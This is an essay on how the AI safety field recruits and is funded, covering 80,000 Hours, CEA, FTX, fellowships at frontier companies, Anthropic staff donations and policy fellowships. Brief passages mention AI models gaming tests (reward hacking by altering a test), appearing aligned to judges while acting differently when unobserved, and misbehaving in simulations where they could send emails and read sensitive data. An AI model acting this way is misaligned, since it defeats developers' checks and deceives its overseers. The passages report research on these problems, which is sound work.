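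Much of CEA's strategy has focused on growth. In *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), a member of CEA's Forum team expects that from 2027 the organisation will also try to work out which causes and actions help most. This is one person's expectation, but it suggests that CEA, a principles-first organisation, has recently done less to investigate this question than to spread it to more people.

### Was the question still open?

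Comparing causes had been the core of effective altruism, and a critic on the EA Forum took the change at 80,000 Hours, the movement's best-known careers organisation, to mean that the movement considered the comparison finished. Some people defended the change as more honest, because organisers had always judged their success at least partly by how many people took up careers in AI.

The critic thought this defence assumed what was in dispute. If organisers wanted people to do the most good, someone especially good at animal advocacy might have done best to stay with it, and a sceptical student might have found a real flaw in the case for focusing on AI. If organisers mainly wanted recruits for AI safety, they had invited students to an open discussion without telling them which answer they hoped for.

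Open Philanthropy's surveys of 2020 and 2023 give some support to the claim about how organisers measured success. Open Philanthropy used them to evaluate its grants to university groups and other programmes. They covered people working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so, so a student whom a group had inspired to work on malaria would not have counted in the group's favour. But the team behind the surveys existed to recruit people for catastrophic risks, and how it judged grants does not show what each group told its members.

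The complaint is fairly weak against 80,000 Hours because it had published its ranking for nine years. It is stronger against any local group that advertised an open question to first-year students and then reported AI careers to its funder. A commenter on Robinson's post sensibly proposed that funders may pay for recruitment into work on existential risk, but should call it that and not present it as general effective altruism.

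Koehler replied to the critic that every organisation needs a more definite aim than "the good". 80,000 Hours used to aim at career changes in general and now aims to help people make AI go well, but Koehler saw both as means to the same end. Koehler also denied that the analysis was finished. Bowerman had recently spent several weeks comparing problems within AI, such as AI-assisted coups, the welfare of digital minds, and misalignment. The website's internal strategy covered whether readers learned to think impartially and about scale, as well as whether they moved towards a useful job.

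This is good evidence that 80,000 Hours still thinks about priorities, but Koehler's examples are all within AI, so they don't address the critic's worry about someone better suited to another cause.

Jess Binksmith, also writing for 80,000 Hours, hoped that an explicit focus would make its views clearer to readers. It probably does, and people who find the site today are less likely to mistake its advice for neutral guidance. But it doesn't help those who joined earlier under a false impression. In *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a young newcomer thought the change might be justified but complained that the organisation had not consulted the people who relied on it.

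### Telling drift from a change of mind

An organisation can put nearly all its effort into AI and still be open to other causes. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, makes this point in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) using the example of the start-up investor Y Combinator. It will back any company that it expects to make money, and lately most of those have been AI companies. If other kinds of company offered better returns, it would presumably invest in them instead. To be open in the same way, 80,000 Hours would need some way to notice if AI was no longer the best choice.

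A commenter called untanglerfish suggested that 80,000 Hours publicly commit to returning to broader advice if, say, investment in AI fell below a stated sum or models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said it would identify signs that the plan was going wrong. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) calls itself cause-neutral and says it would change course if AI were no longer the most pressing problem, but gives no threshold for doing so.

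Its forecasts are also too loose to serve as one. 80,000 Hours wrote "by 2030" in the announcement but "within the next decade" in another version of it. The 2026 strategy says AI will probably be able to do the most valuable intellectual work by 2040, and possibly much sooner. Staff deliberately chose a cautious date so that the document would not become outdated.

I think a bigger problem is that 80,000 Hours has nearly stopped studying the alternatives. It would probably notice if AI progress stalled, but it is much less likely to notice if another problem became more urgent, or if a new way of working on an old one turned out to be unusually effective. It now relies on other organisations, most of them with smaller audiences, to spot such changes.

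Coefficient Giving, which also considers AI a top priority, is 80,000 Hours' largest funder and had given it over $20 million by 2025, according to the encyclopaedia article *80,000 Hours*. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether 80,000 Hours turned towards AI for good reasons or to suit its funder. CFAR's move towards AI in 2016 raised the same difficulty. A better test would be how 80,000 Hours acted when its own analysis disagreed with its funder's.

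Several kinds of evidence would help to settle the matter:

- what its advisers recommend to people with strong prospects in another cause, since 80,000 Hours says that not everyone should work on AI
- whether local groups describe the same goals to new members as they do in grant applications
- whether staff who come to doubt the focus on AI can say so and keep their influence

On present evidence, 80,000 Hours seems to have changed its priorities deliberately rather than drifted. It announced the change, gave reasons that critics could examine, and had held the underlying view for years. AI has also advanced quickly since then, which supports its forecast. The organisation has also been willing to cut back work that fails its own tests. After spending $4.8 million on advertising over two and a half years, it concluded that the adverts were not attracting the most promising people cheaply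 enough and cut the budget.

CEA is harder to judge because it has kept its general mission while giving AI the most attention. Robinson himself saw how this focus could reinforce itself. CEA partly follows the views of people who have thought hard about which causes matter, and consults them at an invitation-only meeting. If they favour existential risk, CEA may invite more people who work on it, and the next group will favour it even more. CEA could therefore shift gradually towards existential risk without ever announcing the change.

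### What FTX cost AI safety

An ally can also damage the cause it supports. Sam Bankman-Fried was effective altruism's most celebrated donor in 2022, and the FTX Future Fund, which opened that February, made grants for AI safety, pandemic prevention and the growth of the movement. FTX went bankrupt that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

The fund had considerable influence for something that lasted about nine months. In Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, seven of the 329 respondents named it among the four main influences on their careers, while six named MATS.

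The collapse left many grantees without money they had been promised. Those who had hired staff expecting the money had to find another funder quickly, and those who had already received theirs had to worry that FTX's creditors would demand it back. The field again had only one very large donor.

According to Robinson and Howie, many organisations, including CEA, never learned to raise money during the boom because they could always ask Open Philanthropy or FTX. People in the movement came to think of money as practically unlimited, and ordinary donors felt undervalued. CEA's own spending rose from $6.9 million in 2021 to $25.1 million in 2023, far faster than its staff grew. It cut $5.9 million in 2024, mainly from events.

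The crisis also took up managers' time. 80,000 Hours and CEA were both part of the charity Effective Ventures. After the collapse, 80,000 Hours' chief executive, Howie Lempel, left to run Effective Ventures' British arm. 80,000 Hours had interim leadership until January 2024 and found it hard to make ambitious plans. Public interest in AI was rising fast in those months, so AI safety probably gained fewer recruits because of the delay. 80,000 Hours separated from Effective Ventures in April 2025.

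FTX's effect on AI safety's reputation is harder to measure. In early 2025, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that people who had heard of effective altruism mostly viewed it favourably. Earlier research had found that few people knew much about it. These surveys asked about effective altruism, not AI safety, but they make it unlikely that FTX turned the general public against AI safety.

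The damage was more visible among people the field wanted to hire or persuade. CEA's communications team struggled to recruit, partly because candidates were nervous about the movement's image. One had been reluctant to apply for any job that would put effective altruism on her CV. The association also made it easy for political opponents to attack the field. But MacAskill points out that effective altruism had made enemies over other issues, including Sam Altman's brief removal as head of OpenAI and a California bill to regulate AI, so FTX can't account for all the hostility.

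### Recruiting without effective altruism

Recruiting directly into AI safety became much more common after FTX collapsed in November 2022, but the argument for it is older. In June 2022, Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy wrote that recruiters who cared most about existential risk should talk more about that risk and about transformative technology, and less about effective altruism. MacAskill, who quotes Zabel's post, thinks that FTX's collapse and the surge of interest in AI sped up the change. On many campuses, AI safety groups are now replacing effective altruism groups.

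The direct route has several advantages. Students who already use AI every day don't need a course on moral philosophy before they will listen to an argument about its risks. The direct route is also faster, which matters if little time remains, and it can appeal to people who dislike effective altruism or have no interest in it. A group that calls itself an AI safety group tells its members what it hopes they will do, so it avoids the critic's main complaint.

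MacAskill nevertheless thinks the change has gone too far. He argues first that people with an effective altruist outlook tend to do much more valuable work on AI safety than others. He quotes a list of prominent figures with ties to the movement, including Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, and says that many of his other examples are too sensitive to publish.

The list is weak evidence. When most people entered the field through effective altruism, most of the field's leading figures would have ties to the movement whether or not its ideas made them better at their work. The list also includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was working on AI before the movement existed. Supporting the claim would require comparing people who entered at the same time by different routes. Even if recruits from effective altruism are three times as valuable, an AI safety group that brings in four times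 as many people is still the better choice.

MacAskill's other argument, that effective altruists are more likely to look for neglected work, seems stronger to me. Technical AI safety has fellowships, jobs and, at some companies, starting packages worth around $1 million a year. Hardly anyone trains people to work on the welfare of AI systems, the risk that a small group will use AI to seize power, or how AI could help people to reason better. Someone who enters the field for an interesting job in technical research has little reason to seek out these areas, though MacAskill concedes that they do not yet have many jobs.

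MacAskill adds that students suit this work. A typical group member is 20 and, he assumes, needs three years to start contributing to AI safety, so a student starting in 2025 would contribute in 2028 at the earliest. Questions about power and digital minds will remain important after 2028. But three years may be an overestimate for the best students, since Kairos now estimates five to nine months for its most promising participants. MacAskill also accepts that AI safety groups are enjoying a boom that an effective altruism group in the same place would miss.

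Direct recruitment can also leave people unclear about what they are being recruited for. Koehler warned of people taking any job with "AI safety" in the title without asking whether it helps. The critic of 80,000 Hours had met several people who had finished a BlueDot course and seemed unaware that anyone worried about existential risk. BlueDot has since introduced a course on AGI strategy, and MacAskill was pleased to find AI-enabled coups on its reading list. This suggests an AI safety programme can teach much of what he values without teaching effective altruism.

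He would like universities to have both kinds of group, with some shared events, and would like AI safety groups to cover a wider range of problems. That would have few drawbacks where there are enough organisers. Where only one or two students are willing to organise, they will have to choose one kind, and an AI group is likely to attract more people.

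## When frontier AI companies hire the people trained

Arden Koehler's warning about taking any job with "AI safety" in the title matters most when the employer is a frontier AI company. These companies offer some of the best-paid safety jobs, but they also build the systems safety researchers worry about. A fellowship may therefore train someone who ends up adding to the danger.

### How many alumni work there

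No fellowship appears to publish the share of its alumni who work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The nearest figure is Chris Clay's estimate, in the comments on *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, that around 30 of the 647 alumni (4.5%) worked at such companies but not on their safety teams.

The number of alumni on company safety teams is less certain. About 80% of the alumni, or roughly 520 people, worked in AI safety, and Clay found that most of those were in the non-profit sector. So fewer than 260 can have been on company safety teams, even if none worked for governments or universities. Including the other 30, between 4.5% and 45% of alumni worked at frontier AI companies, and the share is presumably well below the upper limit.

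Clay's data are mildly reassuring, with about 17 people working in AI safety for each one at a company outside its safety teams. If all these jobs were equally replaceable, the harm would outweigh the benefit only if the average person in the smaller group did more than 17 times as much harm as the average safety worker does good. Some of the 30 may also work on security or policy, which could reduce risk. But Clay's LinkedIn data probably miss some people who left safety work. The calculation also assumes that everyone on a company's safety team does only good, which critics dispute.

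Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes the careers of several people, including Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI. As a new student at Harvard, he was given a book on existential risk and joined a group of seven to ten people who met weekly to discuss it. He later attended a long workshop and a research bootcamp, became director of Harvard's AI safety group, and joined OpenAI after several people persuaded him to.

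Companies also seek out recruits. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* That was more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory.

### Fellowships run by the companies

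Some companies now train newcomers themselves. Anthropic launched its fellows programme in 2024 as a six-month pilot in which 10–15 people would work full time on AI safety research with Anthropic mentors. By 2026 the programme lasted four months and took several cohorts a year. According to the call for applications, *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, fellows received $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. The weekly stipend is about three times what MATS paid in summer 2026, although MATS also covered housing and meals.

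Over 80% of the first cohort produced papers, and more than 40% joined Anthropic full time, which is at least five to seven people if the cohort was the size Anthropic had planned. Many of the others took full-time safety jobs elsewhere. In its advertisement for security fellows, Anthropic says instead that over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received an offer. Both can be true if nearly everyone accepted, or if the figures cover different cohorts. Neither figure covers which teams the fellows joined or whether they were still doing safety work a year later.

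The same advertisement seeks people who would be interested in a permanent job at Anthropic, and says that a strong performance may show that someone would fit in there. The fellowship is therefore partly a long job trial. This is a sensible way to hire, but it gives Anthropic the first chance to recruit people a non-profit might have wanted.

The programme has also broadened. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks for the cohort starting in January 2027: AI safety, AI security, economics and policy, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), and "ML Systems & Performance" (usually making models train and run faster). The last two can serve safety research, and applicants still need an interest in reducing catastrophic risk. But companies also need these skills to build more capable models, so applicants should ask what the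 projects are for. If many fellows on these tracks go on to capabilities work, the programme will have drifted from the purpose of the 2024 pilot.

OpenAI (2026) announced its own Safety Fellowship on 6 April as a pilot running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows come from outside the company, work with OpenAI mentors, and must produce a substantial piece of work such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. The fellowship's priorities include testing models for dangerous behaviour, overseeing AI agents and preventing serious misuse. OpenAI provides a stipend and computing power, but does not give fellows access to its internal systems. It has not said how many fellows it expected to take or hire, and the first cohort is still at work.

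Constellation, an allied non-profit, is helping to run OpenAI's fellowship. Fellows can work at Constellation, and OpenAI directs questions about applications to a Constellation email address. OpenAI also takes fellows through MATS, so people can work with its safety team without joining a company-run programme. These arrangements give newcomers more mentors, which the field badly needs, but they also make it harder to tell independent training from company recruitment.

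### The fossil fuel comparison

The worry predates both programmes. In 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote that AI safety already worked as if oil companies and environmental activists all belonged to one "fossil fuel community". In his analogy, Exxon would work on fossil fuel capabilities and Greenpeace on fossil fuel safety. They would go to the same parties, and an activist who got bored of protesting might become a coal baron.

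He argued that people worried about AI had helped to found the leading companies, as well as going to work for them. Shane Legg wrote a doctoral thesis on superintelligence before co-founding DeepMind. OpenAI's founders presented it as a way to prevent a disaster, and some of its safety researchers later left to start Anthropic. By his account, most of Anthropic's $580 million funding round in 2022 came from rationalists and effective altruists who believed in its concern for safety.

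Even so, Alexander thought the case for turning against the companies was "pretty slim". He argued that shaming them would do most harm to the companies that could feel shame, which would give the lead to rivals that cared less. He asked whether readers would rather OpenAI built superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. The companies also paid for good safety teams and gave them the newest models. And AI safety needed to recruit ordinary AI researchers, who might come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists if it turned against the companies.

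The argument about rivals depends on how long the delay would be, and Alexander admitted that he had made up the dates. He added that if the choice were between 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might be enough to transform safety research. The argument also assumes that the companies with a safety culture can use their lead to be careful, which is harder to believe when several of them are racing one another. In 2026 Google was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI on coding, and all three have roots in the group that Alexander described.

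His argument is also about whether a movement should publicly attack companies, which is a separate question from whether a fellowship should supply them with staff. Someone could think such attacks are unwise and still advise graduates to work elsewhere.

### How hiring can increase the risk

A company gains skills when it hires a fellowship's alumni, and it may gain a better reputation too. OpenAI announced its fellowship hours after a *New Yorker* investigation reported that it had dissolved two safety teams and had stopped listing safety among its most significant activities in tax filings, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). The timing is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives, because a programme like this takes a while to plan, but the announcement still gave the company a safety effort to cite. Effective altruism's main website helped to promote the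 programme with an AI-generated listing, *Safety Fellowship*, which gave "direct high impact on an important cause" as one of the ways the programme could do good.

Safety research can also improve the product. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model writes two answers to a request, and a person chooses the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, which gives each answer a score *r*. In the standard version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

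1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

RLHF trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer, whatever their reasons for preferring them. It can teach a model to refuse to explain how to make a weapon, and it can also teach a model to answer clearly and follow instructions, which makes it more useful to customers. Researchers concerned about safety did much of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind, and OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

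Critics argue that RLHF made AI profitable sooner and so attracted money that sped up the race. They also say it may teach a model to please the people who judge it without changing what the model would do unobserved. Defenders of RLHF reply that companies had strong commercial reasons to invent something similar, that a model that ignores instructions is not safe either, and that researchers had to try the simple method to find out where it fails.

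Much of this dispute depends on how soon others would have developed the method. If they would have taken only a few more months, the safety researchers did little harm by developing it sooner, but they also deserve little credit for making models better behaved. Defending the work on the grounds that it would have happened anyway therefore means giving up the claim to most of its benefits.

Current projects can also serve both safety and commercial goals. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* offers fellows topics including reward hacking and automated AI research. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted, for example by altering a test instead of fixing the program. Preventing it makes an AI agent more trustworthy and easier to sell. Automated AI research might produce more safety work, but a company could use the same tools to build its next model faster.

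People as well as methods can move from safety to capabilities work. A safety researcher who switches within the same company can keep their colleagues and shares. The companies do not appear to publish how many do. Clay's figure of 30 covers only one point in time and doesn't distinguish people who switched from those who never worked on safety.

Hopes of a job may also soften criticism. A fellow who wants an offer from Anthropic has a reason not to attack its policies in public. So does a MATS fellow whose mentor works at OpenAI, because a mentor's reference matters so much in hiring. There is little direct evidence of this effect, perhaps because it is hard to observe what people decide not to write. Anthropic's fellows have published unwelcome findings about AI models, including how models misbehaved in simulations where they could send emails and read sensitive information. This shows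 that fellows in a company programme can report technical problems, but it is much weaker evidence that they feel free to say the company should delay a release.

### What companies can offer

The main argument for working at a frontier AI company is access. Its safety staff can study a model before release, examine its internal workings and change how the company trains it, while outsiders usually have to wait for the public version. Outsiders can still do a lot with open models, but some questions are very hard to study from outside, such as how a company's staff should supervise the AI agents they use.

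Company programmes differ in how much access they give fellows to internal systems. OpenAI's fellows get money, computing and mentors, but they can't use its internal systems, which are the main thing a company has and a non-profit lacks. Anthropic's fellows have helped to trace how a language model reaches an answer and have released their tools. They have also developed ways to block whole classes of attempts to get round a model's safeguards after seeing only a handful of examples. Published tools and methods can help the rest of the field even if every fellow then joins Anthropic.

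Influence over a company's decisions could matter more than any paper. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and led the February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company should manage dangerous capabilities. Few outsiders could affect a company's rules so directly. But Karnofsky was already prominent and is married to one of Anthropic's founders, so his case is weak evidence of what a new hire from a fellowship could do. He has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down, which supporters consider realistic and critics would expect from an insider.

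Fellows have much less power than he does. In *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*, Waters (2026) points out that people on such programmes usually have no direct authority over product releases, and that OpenAI gave no details of how it would use their findings in product decisions.

Even a large team can lose influence when managers reorganise. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Google was preparing to move about 90 people who worked on responsible AI out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, closer to its lobbyists. Some staff feared that the team would become less independent and less able to find risks in new models. This move and OpenAI's reported decision to dissolve some of its teams suggest that the number of safety staff is a poor measure of their influence,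 and that a better measure is whether they can delay a release when they disagree with the people selling it.

### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Someone can also leave an allied organisation to build the technology that its supporters fear. Epoch AI is a non-profit that measures and forecasts AI progress, and Bergal lists it among the larger organisations doing safety or policy work. In April 2025 its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu announced a start-up called Mechanize with Ege Erdil, also of Epoch, and Matthew Barnett, who had already left Epoch. Mechanize aimed at "the full automation of all work" and estimated its potential market from total wages worldwide, about $60 trillion a year.

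Mechanize planned to build simulated workplaces where AI agents would learn to use a computer, complete long tasks, work with others and recover from setbacks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for ‘Automation of All Work’*. This is similar to testing AI, where a research group gives a model a task and grades the result. A developer can train the model to do better by repeating the same task many times and using the grade as a reward. Experience of measuring AI progress is therefore useful for speeding it up.

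The launch drew harsh reactions. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic saw the launch as nearly confirming that Epoch's research had been feeding into frontier capabilities work all along. One of Epoch's directors joked in response about getting "a comms crisis" for a birthday, according to the Arab Times article *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI*.

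Besiroglu defended the company by arguing that automation would bring explosive growth, higher living standards and products nobody can yet imagine. He said wages might rise, because people would become more valuable in the roles AI could not fill, and if wages fell, people would still have income from rents, dividends and government support. This answers the charge that Mechanize would make workers poorer, at least for workers who own assets or receive generous government support. It doesn't address Elmore's objection that more powerful AI is dangerous.

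Calling Besiroglu a traitor assumes that he once shared his critics' aims. Epoch's stated purpose was to examine what drives AI and forecast its effects, which people can do without wanting to slow it down. Its supporters should therefore have expected some of its staff to hold other views. The accusation about Epoch's research is also hard to judge, because companies, governments and safety researchers can all use public data on AI trends, and three people leaving doesn't show who benefited most from it.

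Mechanize's later funding and its deal with Google make it harder to dismiss the matter as a few people changing jobs. Early in 2026 Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. By August Google was discussing a deal of around $1.5 billion to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff, mainly to improve AI coding (SiliconANGLE, *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal*, 2026). Mechanize then had about 35 employees (Dina, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, 2026). Google completed a deal by September, and Besiroglu and more than ten engineers moved to Google DeepMind (IT之家, *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板*, 2026).

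Defenders of capabilities jobs often say that the company would have hired someone else, which is plausible for an ordinary engineer at a company with thousands of applicants. It is less plausible for a team that Google paid so much for, even though part of the price was for technology. A few unusually able people may therefore account for most of the harm, just as a few exceptional recruits may account for most of the good. Clay's ratio of 17 to one would not reflect this, because everyone has equal weight in it.

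### Donations from Anthropic's staff

Companies may soon influence the field through money as well as jobs. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund, and it matches its 5,300 employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own.

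Coefficient Giving has directed just over $8 billion to all causes since 2014, so even a small part of this money could transform AI safety. Spending 1% of the founders' pledge on field-building over ten years would provide $112 million a year, three-quarters of what Coefficient's capacity-building team spent in 2025.

It is uncertain how much employees will give to AI safety. Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the price may fall before then. Some will prefer to fund global health, animal welfare or political campaigns. Others may take years to decide, or never give much. Several senior people at Anthropic have signed a pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities, but the pledge is not legally binding.

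Another large group of donors would reduce the field's dependence on Coefficient. It could also create a new dependence, because these donors' wealth comes from Anthropic, which many safety groups are supposed to scrutinise. A testing organisation that expects a gift of Anthropic shares now worth $10 million would lose $1 million if it published a finding that lowered the share price by 10%, even if the donor never interfered. Donors could remove this incentive by selling the shares first and giving the cash.

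Transformer quotes an EA Forum commenter who predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". They might give generously to technical research and company-friendly rules, but little to groups that want to stop AI development. Those groups would then grow more slowly than the others, without anyone having to silence them. The commenter also warned that opponents could portray organisations that take the money as lobbyists for Anthropic's shareholders.

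Anthropic's policy recommends that independent bodies review companies' safety claims, and requires those bodies to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's staff share social circles with many potential reviewers and could become major donors to them. A reviewer who owns no shares in Anthropic might therefore still rely on people who do.

In March 2026 safety organisations had very different rules about such gifts.

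| Organisation | Position on money from frontier AI companies or their staff |
|---|---|
| METR, which tests AI models | Refuses money from the companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
| Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI | Refuses money from the companies and personal gifts from their employees |
| Epoch AI | Accepts money from large AI companies |
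| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI | No published policy on gifts from employees |

METR says it is usually stricter than its written rule and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Tarbell's rule is the clearest, but it deserves no special credit for appearing in this comparison, because Tarbell publishes Transformer, which collected the policies. A total ban suits journalists and evaluators, who must be able to criticise Anthropic and be believed. It makes less sense for a group that teaches introductory courses, where refusing the money could mean many fewer places for students and protect little.

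Even a strict ban is hard to apply when money passes through an intermediary. Coefficient and Longview Philanthropy advise wealthy donors and run funds that pool gifts from several people. This keeps donors at a distance from grantees, but an organisation might refuse a cheque from an Anthropic employee and then receive the same money through a fund. Coefficient's own main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. He and Cari Tuna moved their stake to a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it. Funds could help by telling each grantee how much of its grant came from staff or shareholders of frontier AI companies.

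Pooling the money would also bring in few new ideas if Anthropic's staff leave their decisions to Coefficient. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in July 2026 that there was plenty of room for other organisations and that he did not expect Coefficient to be overwhelmingly dominant.

### Facts that would settle the question

Whether hiring alumni does more good than harm depends partly on what those people would otherwise have done. Suppose companies hire 100 alumni for safety roles, of whom 60 would otherwise have done equally useful work at non-profits and 40 would not have worked on safety at all. If all 100 spend all their time on safety, the field gains 40 person-years of work each year. If they spend a fifth of their time on work that mainly improves the product, they do 80 person-years of safety work, only 20 more than the 60 they would have done anyway. The companies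 also get 20 person-years of capabilities work, though they might have found other people to do most of it.

The numbers are invented, but fellowships and companies could collect real ones. Fellowships could publish how many alumni work at each company, on which teams, and how many have moved from safety to capabilities work after one year and after three. Anthropic could track the careers of people it narrowly rejects for its fellowship. If most of them go on to do safety research at non-profits, its programme is probably taking people from those organisations more than it is enlarging the field.

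Evidence that safety staff influence a company would have to come from decisions in which the company gave something up. The most useful record would list the times safety staff asked for a release to be delayed or changed, and what the company then did. A company that often agreed would strengthen the case for sending it able people. If it nearly always went ahead on schedule, access to its models would be almost the only justification for the jobs, and the amount of safety research it published for competitors and outside researchers to use would show how much that access was worth.

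Organisations that take money from Anthropic's staff and then publish something damaging about Anthropic will help show whether such donations compromise independence. If their funding does not fall afterwards, the worry will look exaggerated. It will look justified if such reports become rare among groups that accept the money but not among groups that refuse it.

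## Political allies: policy fellowships and public campaign groups

A government can require every AI company to take safety precautions, while safety staff can only ask their own employer to take them. But few officials know much about AI, and few AI safety researchers have worked in government, although employers in AI policy value that experience. Some field-builders therefore place trained people in government offices. Others try to mobilise the public to give politicians a reason to act.

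### How Horizon places experts in Washington

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American non-profit, has placed people who understand AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in US policy jobs since 2022. Its fellows work full time for one or two years in federal agencies, congressional offices and committees, or think tanks. They need no policy experience. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) encouraged current students to apply for jobs starting in 2027.

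Horizon chooses the fellows first, gives them about ten weeks of part-time online training, and helps them find a host. It pays their salaries, and the host directs their work. Past hosts include the White House, the Department of Commerce, the Department of War and Senate committees. According to a notice at Rutgers, pay ranges from $78,000 to more than $190,000. Salaries for a cohort of 35 would therefore cost roughly $2.7 million to $6.7 million a year.

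In a January 2026 job advertisement on MisuJob, Horizon reported more than 80 placements since 2022 and another 35 fellows for 2026, its largest cohort yet. It also claimed a 100% placement rate, which isn't comparable with MATS's 75–80% because the two figures measure different things. Horizon's is the share of fellows who found a host, which should be fairly easy when the host gets an expert for free. Horizon said only that "a large majority" of alumni stay in policy and public service, which could mean 60% or 95%. The Talos Fellowship, which does similar work in Europe, reports that 70% of its alumni have gone into AI policy.

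Replaceability is less of a problem for Horizon than for most programmes, because a fellow gives a congressional office an AI specialist it could not have afforded, rather than taking a job another candidate would have filled. How much good a fellow does depends on the host. A fellow on a committee drafting an AI bill could affect the law for years, while one whose host loses interest in AI may spend the time on something else.

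### Who pays the fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention away from present harms such as bias and towards speculative catastrophes, and would favour licensing rules that suited leading AI companies with ties to Open Philanthropy. They considered the influence hidden because voters could easily find out which senator a fellow worked for, but not who paid the fellow.

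Horizon defends itself by saying that it leaves the work to the host. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that a donor might dictate a clause in a bill. Scientific societies have also paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s, so outside funding for congressional staff is not new. But Horizon can still have some influence without giving orders, because it decides what the training covers and which applicants hosts can choose from. If it preferred applicants who worried about catastrophic risk, the advice reaching Congress would change even if every fellow served their host loyally.

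Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* give a rough picture of Horizon's funding. They record $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main donor, gave $11.8 million (39%). Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage accounts for individual donors, so the filings name the intermediary but not the donor. Horizon is therefore less dependent on one funder than the Politico story might suggest, but outsiders can't tell who provided nearly half of its money. Horizon could answer much of the criticism by publishing the donors' names.

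Suspicion of this kind of funding has continued under the Trump administration. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, reported in 2025 that senior officials were watching how AI safety money reached policy groups, and readily dismissed advice they could trace to the field's major funders. Effective altruism's poor reputation after FTX added to the suspicion. Horizon's cohorts have nevertheless more than doubled in size since it began. It does not publish how many current fellows work for the administration, so the growth may have been mostly in placements with Congress and think tanks.

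Congress will probably want more policy fellows. The Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and the law firm WilmerHale expects them to use hearings, document requests and subpoenas to examine how agencies handle AI and how companies test their models (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Staff who understand the answers would be useful whatever their views on catastrophic risk.

### Protesters, students and political donors

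PauseAI, the best-known protest group, campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its 2025 campaign against Google DeepMind made national headlines in Britain. Street protests have so far been small. In March 2026, a demonstration called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco, where Holly Elmore of PauseAI US spoke. The field's training programmes now train campaigners as well as researchers. The demonstration's organiser, Michaël Trazzi, had been through the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for people who make videos and other content about AI safety.

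Encode began as a youth organisation and has worked on narrower issues, including laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It does not ask its supporters to accept a theory about superintelligence.

Far more money goes to elections. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates if it does not coordinate with them. The Public First network, which wants binding rules for frontier AI companies, has one super PAC for each party. Kate Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute, writes in a guide to AI's political factions that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's non-profit arm, and that Anthropic's chief executive and some of its researchers gave to its super PACs. Anthropic is therefore a major funder of the campaign to regulate frontier AI companies, including itself. It may sincerely want strict rules,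 but it can also afford to comply with rules that would burden smaller rivals.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together also oppose candidates friendly to the AI industry, but for different reasons. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) calls them populists because they are less concerned with the technology itself than with who controls it. News reports usually group them with Public First as "pro-safety". Guardrails' funders include teachers' unions and AI-industry employees, and two Democratic campaigners lead Tomorrow Together.

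### Leicht's argument against a mass movement

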